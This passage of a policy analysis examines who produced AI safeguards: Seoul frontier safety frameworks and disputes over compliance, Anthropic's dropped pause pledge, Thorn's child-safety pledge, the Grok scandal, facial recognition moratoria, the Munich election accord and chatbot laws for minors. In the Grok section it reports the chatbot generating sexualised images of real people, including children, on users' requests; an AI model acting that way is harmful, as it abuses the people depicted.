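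Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

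Most of the criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Some individual results are more relevant to those promises. No company scored above 50% for a policy of halting development when its safeguards prove insufficient, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta, for instance, would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so it could continue with a dangerous model if a rival's model was equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

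The frameworks also do badly on two of the Seoul text's conditions for thresholds. The first is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. The second is that companies should set their thresholds with outside input. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and the highest score was Google DeepMind's 10%.

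Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, so a company with good but unpublished practices would get a low score. They also graded the presence of a commitment and not its quality, so a company could score well for defining a threshold far too high to prevent a disaster.

### Whether companies follow them

The best-documented dispute over compliance concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it usually describes a model's safety tests. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's Seoul pledge of transparency. According to TIME, Google published a short model card 22 days after release and a 17-page version on 28 April.

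That August 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*. Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it. (Both articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.)

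The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, which weakens the complaint about lateness. It does require companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. Google also called the release "experimental", a poor excuse for a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of free users.

The parliamentarians had a better case about outside testing. Signatories had promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing their models, but Google did not say until August whether the British institute had tested this model. This is the nearest Google came to a breach, though a company could argue that a general explanation in its framework is enough.

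Other leading companies have had similar disputes:

- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.
- OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the release. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. If that was right, the commitments did not apply.
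- Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, according to Nolan.

The xAI case is the most serious because changing a threshold after a model has crossed it defeats the purpose of setting one in advance, even if the company had other reasons for the change.

These four companies are a third of the twelve with frameworks, but the overall rate of non-compliance is unknown because nobody has audited all twelve and critics don't choose their targets at random. PauseAI's British director told TIME that his group focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. A smaller company could ignore its framework entirely and not receive a letter from parliamentarians.

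### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

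Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still contains some firm promises. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rival models are just as dangerous, it must explain this in the report. When that is a major reason, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

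Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations: if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models had contained catastrophic risk and it had not yet matched them. In the more worrying case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, it does not promise to stop. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of the policy, up to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and retains the appendix on competitors.

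Critics reacted angrily. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises could be trusted. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release dangerous models and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could have triggered a pause.

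The revision fits Anthropic's own interests better than it fits the Seoul text. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for what competitors do. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could conclude that the absolute risk was high and still release the model because one more such model would add little risk.

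Anthropic has two possible defences. The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds using any relevant risk factor, so it could define them by how much danger its model adds to what already exists. But a model could then become tolerable merely because a rival had released something equally dangerous. The better defence is a clause near the beginning of the text, under which companies' approaches "may evolve" if they publicly explain why. The clause refers to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to withhold dangerous models. Anthropic followed this procedure by publishing its new policy, its reasons and a list of changes.

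Anthropic's revision is therefore probably compatible with the Seoul commitments as a whole, but only because they allowed each company to abandon the most important promise in them, which the revision contradicts. The conflict began before 2026. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, and that the second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent precautions. Anthropic published the second version in October 2024, five months after Seoul. By 2025 OpenAI's framework had a similar exception.

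The change may matter less where frameworks are compulsory. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. But no law covered in the preceding sections requires a company to pause because its precautions fall short of those it promised at Seoul.

### How much credit governments deserve

The case for crediting governments is based on timing. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the summit opened, and Google DeepMind had published its framework just four days earlier. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had them, and the number was the same in December. If companies had only been copying Anthropic at their own pace, the number would probably have kept growing after the deadline.

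There are other explanations. The companies most interested in safety may all have published by then, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were about to take effect. A threat of British legislation is less likely to have been decisive. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, had said during the election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025, when most of the frameworks were due, the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

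Without the summit, most of the nine later frameworks would probably not have appeared by March 2025 (about 80% confidence). Government involvement also went beyond announcing the promises. Britain's AI Security Institute organised a conference before the deadline for experts from the signatory companies and others working on frameworks.

By brokering the commitments, the two governments therefore helped produce the safeguard in one sense, since they asked for it and probably spread it from three companies to twelve. But METR and a few developers had worked out its content before the summit, and the governments could not enforce it. They had no power to object when eight signatories missed the deadline for a framework and never produced one, or when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

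The Seoul commitments are a partial counterexample to the idea that developers guard against catastrophe and governments against present harm. Companies wrote these policies at governments' request, which refutes the claim that developers spread catastrophic-risk safeguards entirely on their own initiative. The frameworks also give less support than they seem to for the claim that developers supplied the substance of the safeguards, because the original idea came from a nonprofit.

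### The five roles at Seoul

The first three frameworks need a separate column because they were already public when the governments announced the commitments.

| Role | First three frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024 | Seoul commitments and the nine later frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | Mixed: METR proposed the approach, and the British government asked for policies before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs | State: the British and South Korean governments |
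| Wrote it | Mixed: METR supplied the concept, and each developer chose its own thresholds and precautions | Developer for the frameworks; unproven for the Seoul text |
| Made it binding | Nobody at the time; later laws require frameworks from some developers | Nobody at Seoul; later laws require frameworks from some developers |
| Carries it out | Developer: with disputes over OpenAI's and Google's safety reports | Developer: nine of the 17 other signatories have published a framework |
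| Checks it | Civil society: METR, SaferAI and others, mostly from published documents | Civil society: the same groups, with no power to demand evidence |

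## Child-safety pledges by generative AI companies

On 23 April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, ten AI companies brought together by two nonprofits pledged to work against the use of generative AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a harm that was already happening. If the companies produced this safeguard, it is a counterexample to the claim that only states, courts and civil society guarded against present harm. But it fits the claim if the nonprofits produced it and the companies merely agreed to do the work.

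### Who wrote the pledge

Thorn, one of the two nonprofits, builds technology to detect child sexual abuse. The other, All Tech Is Human, is a network for people who work on responsible technology. Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff led the working group behind the pledge, and All Tech Is Human's founder writes that "numerous companies" took part (Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Thorn (2024) attributes the resulting paper to itself, All Tech Is Human and "select participating companies". The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

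The pledge is therefore joint work. Thorn does not name the companies that helped write it, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed which promise. But this brief statement is better evidence of authorship than exists for the White House or Seoul commitments, whose drafters nobody has named. The nonprofits deserve most of the credit for the initiative because they convened and led the group.

The companies also bargained over the terms. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every signatory report its progress quarterly, but some agreed only to annual reports, according to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The three that reported quarterly were Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke, all far smaller than Google or Microsoft. Meta accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate". Its announcement also applies the duty to remove abusive tools only to search engines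 and public hosts of other developers' models, a restriction that is not in Thorn's version.

### What the three principles ask

The pledge covers a model's training, release and maintenance. Under the first principle, "develop", companies promised to find CSAM in their training data, remove it and report it to the authorities. Removing CSAM isn't enough by itself, because a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography can combine the two. Companies therefore promised to address the risk of having both in the same data. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, uses software to separate them, though estimating people's ages has proved harder than recognising sexual content.

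The same principle covers stress-testing, which is red-teaming for abusive material, and provenance, which means marking AI-generated images. Without those marks, the police may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real one is in danger.

Under the second principle, "deploy", companies should block abusive requests and results, let users report problems, and check their own models before releasing them. Companies that host other people's models should keep those that generate CSAM to a minimum. Developers should document what they have done to protect children. Under the third, "maintain", companies should remove abusive models from their platforms and search results, along with "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They should also keep looking for CSAM and invest in better ways of preventing it.

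Meta told Thorn that American federal law forbids creating CSAM even to test a safety system, so a developer can't stress-test its model by asking it for such an image. Google tests with written prompts about grooming and sexualised images, as far as the law permits. Companies therefore can't stress-test their models properly without help from the state. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) calls for partnerships between companies and public bodies that would make fuller testing lawful.

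### The first annual report

Thorn published the first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), in October 2025. It covers all 11 signatories from April 2024 to April 2025. Each company could answer a survey, refer readers to a transparency report it had published, or do both. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare their answers with their promises, and Thorn listed the gaps under the heading "Not Yet Implemented".

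| Company | How it reported | Did Thorn analyse gaps? | Abuse it reported detecting in its AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Existing reports only | No | No figures in Thorn's report |
| Anthropic | Survey and existing report | No | 859 uploads of CSAM |
| Google | Survey and existing report | No | More than 600 uploads of apparent CSAM in 2024 |
| Meta, OpenAI | Survey | No | No figures |
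| Civitai | Survey | Yes | 338,292 abusive prompts |
| Invoke | Survey | Yes | 3,302 abusive prompts |
| Metaphysic | Survey | Yes | None |
| Mistral AI | Survey | In part | No uploads of CSAM |

The report lists gaps for only four companies, none of them among the largest. Nobody compared the answers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic with the pledge, so the lack of a list for them doesn't mean they kept every promise. Some of the answers reveal gaps anyway. Anthropic, for instance, was still setting up a system to match its training data against lists of known CSAM a year after promising to remove such material. The delay was less serious than it would have been at a company that builds image generators, because Anthropic trained no models that produced images, video or audio in that period.

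Thorn states that it did not confirm, investigate or audit what the companies told it. This matters for two of the figures. Mistral reported checking 100% of its datasets for CSAM and related material, but according to a footnote it had filtered them for nudity, which would miss a sexualised picture of a clothed child. By October 2024, Civitai claimed to have stopped more than 400 attempts to upload models made for producing CSAM. Six months later, its total since joining the pledge was 380. A cumulative total can't fall, so Civitai must have corrected a mistake or changed what it counted.

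The figures also measure only what the filters caught, so Mistral's zero could mean that nobody uploaded CSAM or that its filters missed it. Google reported evaluating more than 700,000 model responses for child safety in 2024, but did not report how many were unsafe. Civitai accounts for 99% of the abusive prompts in the table, so readers can infer little from the total about the other signatories.

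Thorn is not wholly independent either. Portnoff led the group that drafted the pledge, then co-wrote the report on it. Thorn also supplies detection software to OpenAI and others, 86 companies in all by the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 mid-year update* (2026). This work gives Thorn expertise, but also a reason to recommend specialised detection tools and stay on good terms with the companies that use them.

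### Civitai under the three principles

Civitai runs a site where people share image models, including some made for abuse. Thorn checked Civitai's answers against the whole pledge.

Little of the first principle applied to Civitai, which trains no models and so had no training data to clean or models of its own to stress-test. Every image and video generated on its site carried metadata recording where it came from. But anyone can strip metadata, so Portnoff and Simpson reported that Civitai had not yet implemented provenance that can withstand abuse.

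Deployment was harder. For models running on its own servers, Civitai scanned the prompts and the resulting images, and staff reviewed whatever the software flagged. They confirmed 191 images as AI-generated CSAM and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. The true number may well be higher, since Civitai said its image detectors were only 75% to 80% accurate.

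Civitai's main weakness was in hosting. It did not test whether newly uploaded models could produce CSAM before offering them to the public, and relied instead on names, tags, sample images and users' complaints. It removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce it, and restored 15 of them with added protections. It still hosted models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which in November 2024 was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums about child abuse. Civitai had equipped models on its own servers with a component that suppresses abusive concepts, but had not extended it to everything on the site.

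Under the third principle, Civitai removed 258 models built specifically to produce CSAM and banned 21,842 accounts for various violations. It prohibited nudify tools, but moderators looked for them only periodically and by hand, so Thorn judged that it wasn't removing them consistently. Civitai also didn't take the standard precaution of comparing images on its site with outside, verified lists of known CSAM, and was still seeking a licence for the software to do so.

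Thorn had listed much the same gaps in July 2024 (Thorn, 2025). Civitai, which reports quarterly, said in October 2024 that it had made no progress since July, citing other work. By April 2025 it had begun scanning generated images and had partly dealt with provenance and nudify tools. It still only planned to test models before hosting them, match images against verified lists and add child-safety information to model descriptions.

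### What the companies added

CSAM was already illegal, and the pledge adds precautions for developers to take before a model generates any image. The criminal ban doesn't specify how a developer should clean a dataset or test a model, or what to do about a model that has learned to combine innocent and pornographic pictures. These precautions can uncover real abuse. Google reported detecting CSAM while preparing training data in 2025, and Civitai found 74 instances in datasets that users had uploaded to customise models.

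Much of this work predates the pledge, however. Google had offered other companies free tools for detecting CSAM since 2014, and Meta said on joining that it already had testers attack its models to find child-exploitation risks. No comparable figures exist from before April 2024, so the pledge's effect on the large companies is unknown. The EU AI Act may have mattered more than the pledge at Mistral, which was waiting for the Act's final details before settling its approach to provenance, stress-testing and child-safety documentation.

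The pledge may have had more influence through rules set by other organizations. Thorn led the drafting of an international standard based on the same principles at the IEEE, a technical standards body, and a working group voted in September 2025 to put the draft to a ballot. Thorn also claims to have helped persuade the drafters of the EU Code of Practice to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. That somewhat overstates the result, because CSAM is not one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, though it could still come under their wider search for risks to safety and fundamental rights.

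Public reporting seems to have lapsed. Going by the first annual report's timetable, a second was due around October 2026, but none appears to have come out. Thorn's summary of its work in the first half of 2026 does not mention the pledge. Thorn had earlier said annual reporting was for companies "who choose to participate", although every signatory had promised to report.

### Grok and the companies that did not sign

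xAI is not among the signatories. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give its chatbot Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

Estimates of the scale vary in quality. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of cases and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the younger group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 CSAM images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The British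 regulator Ofcom more cautiously referred to sexualised images of children that "may amount to" CSAM. Grok clearly produced many such images, but these sources don't establish how many were illegal.

X's safeguards were poor by the standards of the pledge. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She also cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

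The scandal at xAI, which did not sign the pledge, does not show that the pledge protected the companies that did. A company that wants to sell edgy content is less likely both to sign such a pledge and to build strong filters. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image generator, so it may have stayed off the list because of the same attitude that caused the scandal. The comparison also relies on the signatories' unaudited accounts of their own conduct, whereas xAI's failure was exposed.

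Some signatories had similar problems. Civitai was still hosting versions of the offenders' favourite model. Mistral got its image generation from Black Forest Labs, which had not signed, and Mistral had not confirmed what that company did to prevent CSAM. Google and Meta had both promised in 2024 to act against nudify tools. The European Commission questioned them and other companies about these tools in December 2026, but had not thereby found either at fault.

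The Grok case better illustrates a simpler weakness, that a voluntary pledge does nothing about companies that don't join. The pressure over Grok came from public anger and regulators. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation in January under Britain's Online Safety Act. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X later announced limits on Grok's image tool.

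The official response has been slow, though. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle was still waiting for the Commission to decide its own case.

Courts may give the signatories' practices some legal force. Vergnolle cites a lawsuit that accuses xAI of lacking "industry-standard guardrails". If a court accepts that argument, other developers' voluntary practices could help determine what xAI should have done.

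### Laws against the same images

The American deepfake laws of 2019 mainly targeted people who made or shared the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. (NCMEC's "Take It Down" service, which Meta helped develop and OpenAI uses, is a separate tool for removing sexual images of minors.) The Act can limit how far an image spreads, but the victim first has to discover the image.

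The European Union has instead regulated the tools. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* says the ban also covers services without sufficient protections against such misuse. A general image generator must therefore have safeguards, much as it would under the pledge's second principle. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that removing an image after the harm is done is not nearly enough, according to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

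Parliament's Greens led the push for the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, says that Kim van Sparrentak initiated it and that it followed the outrage over Grok. Her colleague Sergey Lagodinsky thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with platforms, so he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the one it had. She is probably right about X, which already had to assess the risks of its service, but that duty would not apply to the maker of a small nudify app.

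The Brussels Times reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 7% is €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaking the Act's rules on systemic risk. In this law, at least, the EU sets heavier penalties for a present harm than for a possible catastrophe.

On the first day of enforcement, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act. In Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that the ban's wording makes protection harder to obtain because it requires victims to be identifiable.

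Britain had announced a similar plan in December 2025, before the worst of the Grok scandal. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reports that the government intended to make it illegal to create or distribute nudify tools.

Who acted first depends on the safeguard. States were first to act against sexual deepfakes, with Virginia's law of March 2019. But the companies and nonprofits agreed on precautions inside AI products more than two and a half years before the EU ban made some of those precautions compulsory.

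### The five roles in child-safety measures

The pledge refutes the claim that developers produced no safeguards against present harm, since some developers helped write it and all the signatories agreed to carry it out. It is only a partial counterexample because a nonprofit led the work.

| Role | Safety by Design pledge, April 2024 | EU ban, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | Civil society: Thorn and All Tech Is Human | State: members of the European Parliament |
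| Wrote it | Mixed: the two nonprofits and some of the companies | State: the EU institutions, with no proof that they drew on the pledge |
| Made it binding | Nobody | State: Parliament and the Council |
| Carries it out | Developer: by its own account, with gaps at all four companies that Thorn analysed | Developer: along with other providers of AI tools, many of which had not complied on the first day |
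| Checks it | Civil society: Thorn collects reports but does not audit them | State: national authorities, where they exist, and the AI Office |

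## Other present-harm safeguards that companies introduced

Three other cases suggest that the child-safety pledge led by Thorn was not an isolated exception to the claim that only states, courts and civil society guarded against present harm. In 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of their facial recognition software. In 2024 technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in elections, and in 2025 chatbot companies began restricting what young people could do with their products. It is less clear how far the companies acted voluntarily.

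### Police use of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, such as one from a security camera, with a database of known faces. A false match can send the police after an innocent person. Critics warned that the software made more mistakes with women and people of colour.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on facial recognition in the same week of June 2020, according to *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), by the privacy group EPIC. On Monday IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. On Wednesday Amazon barred the police from using the facial recognition in Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for a year. On Thursday Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments without a national law "grounded in human rights", according to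 Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (2020).

The immediate pressure came from nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, but campaigners had objected to facial recognition for years. *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) describes complaints from civil rights groups and investors, and a 2018 American Civil Liberties Union test in which Amazon's Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots. IBM had first tried to make the technology more accurate. The digital rights group EFF recounts that photographers criticised IBM in March 2019 for taking images from Flickr to build a more diverse set of faces for training.

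The companies gave up little business because none was a major supplier of facial recognition to the police, according to The Nation Thailand's *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020). The police could still buy the technology elsewhere, so the limits protected people less than they appeared to.

In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). By then some states and cities had passed their own bans or restrictions, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

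Amazon's moratorium still stands, but its wording is narrower than in 2020. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as updated in May 2026, bar "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. They also set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use it in such investigations, including that a trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match. Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency, so federal agencies may fall outside it.

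The Justice Department has disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reports that neither the department nor Amazon would clarify whether that included facial recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly in 2024 that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it. That could be true because the FBI uses only other features, or because the moratorium doesn't apply to the FBI. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to British law enforcement, which Amazon denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

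Microsoft has kept its ban too, and customers must agree to it before they can set up the face service. In May 2024 Microsoft extended the ban to the service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Quartz reported that Microsoft also prohibited police anywhere in the world from using that service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras. A 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct refers to "a state or local police department", which again may leave out federal agencies. It is unproven whether IBM has kept to its decision.

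Two of the three companies have therefore kept a limit on a present harm for six years, although the national law they asked for never passed. This is stronger evidence than the child-safety pledge against the exclusive version of the split, because no nonprofit helped write the limits.

### The Munich election accord

On 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI content at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on foreign and defence policy. PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) names eight companies whose executives attended, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, and mentions 12 others. The number of signatories later reached 27.

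The 2024 elections put obvious pressure on companies to act. According to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), more than 40 countries with over four billion people were due to vote that year. Texas and California had acted before the companies did, passing laws against election deepfakes in 2019.

The signatories made eight commitments. They would develop tools such as watermarks, assess their own models, detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to that content, for instance with labels. They would also share methods with one another, publish their policies, work with civil society, and educate voters. PBS News noted that the accord was voluntary and that the signatories agreed only to take "reasonable precautions".

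A year later the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, examined what the companies had reported about their progress. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used three sources: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates for the accord's website that September, and replies to the center's own questions in December. For each commitment, the center rated a company's report in each source as met, partly met, or unreported, and kept the best of the three ratings. It left out commitments that didn't apply to a company's business. ARM, for example, designs processors and has no platform to moderate.

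About 85% of the companies replied to Warner, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center, and fewer than half sent an update for the website. The reports covered two-thirds of the commitments on average. Google gave details, such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, whereas X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert". Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

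Even a top rating means only that a company described its work well. The study's appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the researchers assumed good faith and did not check the claims. The accord gave outsiders no way to audit those claims and set no common measures of progress.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. We can't credit the accord for this, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. The accord covered only that year's elections, though some of the technology will outlast it. Google has since applied its SynthID watermark to text, but experts told CyberScoop that people can easily bypass such systems. American legislators have passed further laws on political deepfakes, but there is no evidence that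 the content of those laws came from the accord.

### Chatbots and minors

By 2025, roughly half of American teenagers reported using companion chatbots, and 11% used them daily, according to Minnesota's attorney general. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites these figures and is the source for most of the dates below.

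| Date | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Court | A Florida judge allows a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer to proceed |
| 19 August 2025 | Company | xAI announces a children's mode for Grok |
| By 28 August 2025 | Family | A lawsuit accuses OpenAI over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine |
| 2 September 2025 | Company | OpenAI announces parental controls |
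| September 2025 | Families and state | More families sue Character.AI, and California's attorney general tells OpenAI of his "serious concerns" |
| 13 October 2025 | State | California's governor announces the chatbot law SB 243 and a law on age signals, AB 1043 |
| 17 October 2025 | Company | Meta announces parental controls for its chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Company | Character.AI announces a ban on users under 18 |
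| 9 December 2025 | State | A letter from 42 attorneys general asks 13 companies for 16 safeguards |
| 1 January 2026 | State | SB 243 takes effect |
| Early 2026 | Company and nonprofit | OpenAI and Common Sense Media propose a ballot measure on chatbots, then halt it |
| 10 September 2026 | State | Governor Newsom signs SB 1119 |

OpenAI's controls let parents link their account to their teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and get an alert if the system detects acute distress. Meta's controls include daily time limits and chat summaries. Character.AI went furthest, introducing a ban and age verification.

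The committee describes these measures as responses to lawsuits and growing concern. The dates are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. OpenAI announced its controls within about a week of the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, which is very little time to design them, so the lawsuit may have hastened work that had already begun. Meta acted four days after the announcement of SB 243, so the governor's signature is very unlikely to have been the cause. The bill itself might have prompted Meta to act, because legislators had been considering it for months. A campaign group cited in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* estimated that the technology industry had spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against the chatbot bills in the first six months of the session.

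Pending laws explain Character.AI's ban less well. SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots if the operator reminds them every three hours to take a break and takes reasonable measures against sexual content. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. The lawsuits probably put more pressure on Character.AI. The Florida judge had rejected its free-speech defence and let the case go ahead under product liability law, so the company faced possible damages. It later settled.

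Every company measure with a known date came after a pending bill, a lawsuit or both. A pending bill is an official threat, so the state gets credit for asking for the measures that followed it. A lawsuit is a demand from civil society, which includes bereaved families. The companies still chose what the measures contained, but calling the measures simply voluntary would be misleading.

OpenAI also influenced state legislation. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, builds on the framework in the ballot measure that OpenAI proposed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Critics published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own regulations, and the charity Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". Legislators then took up the same subjects, including age checks, risk assessments and audits, through the ordinary legislative process. The content version of the split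 concerns only catastrophic risk, but in this case a developer helped supply the substance of a law against present harm.

According to National Law Review, the final text requires operators to establish a user's age by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child may use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications and generally without memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Among other things, the chatbot must not claim to be conscious, simulate romantic interest in a child or encourage a child to hide that they are using it. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

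Legislators weakened the bill in some ways and strengthened it in others over the summer. The June version required an audit every year, while the final law requires a first audit by 2029 and then one every two years. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the June version as too prescriptive. But the ban on simulated romance partly meets a request from a teachers' union and other supporters who thought the bill was too weak.

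Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 200 children could therefore cost $1 million, the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, California's catastrophic-risk law. The total could be far higher for a popular chatbot.

### The filters in every product

Most of what companies do about present harm happens inside their products, where automatic filters check requests and replies, so pledges and laws may be the wrong things to look at. AWS may scan for abuse on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Microsoft filters content by default unless it has approved a customer for different settings. If each product's filters counted as a safeguard, they would probably be the largest class of safeguards against present harm, and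 developers would have made nearly all of them.

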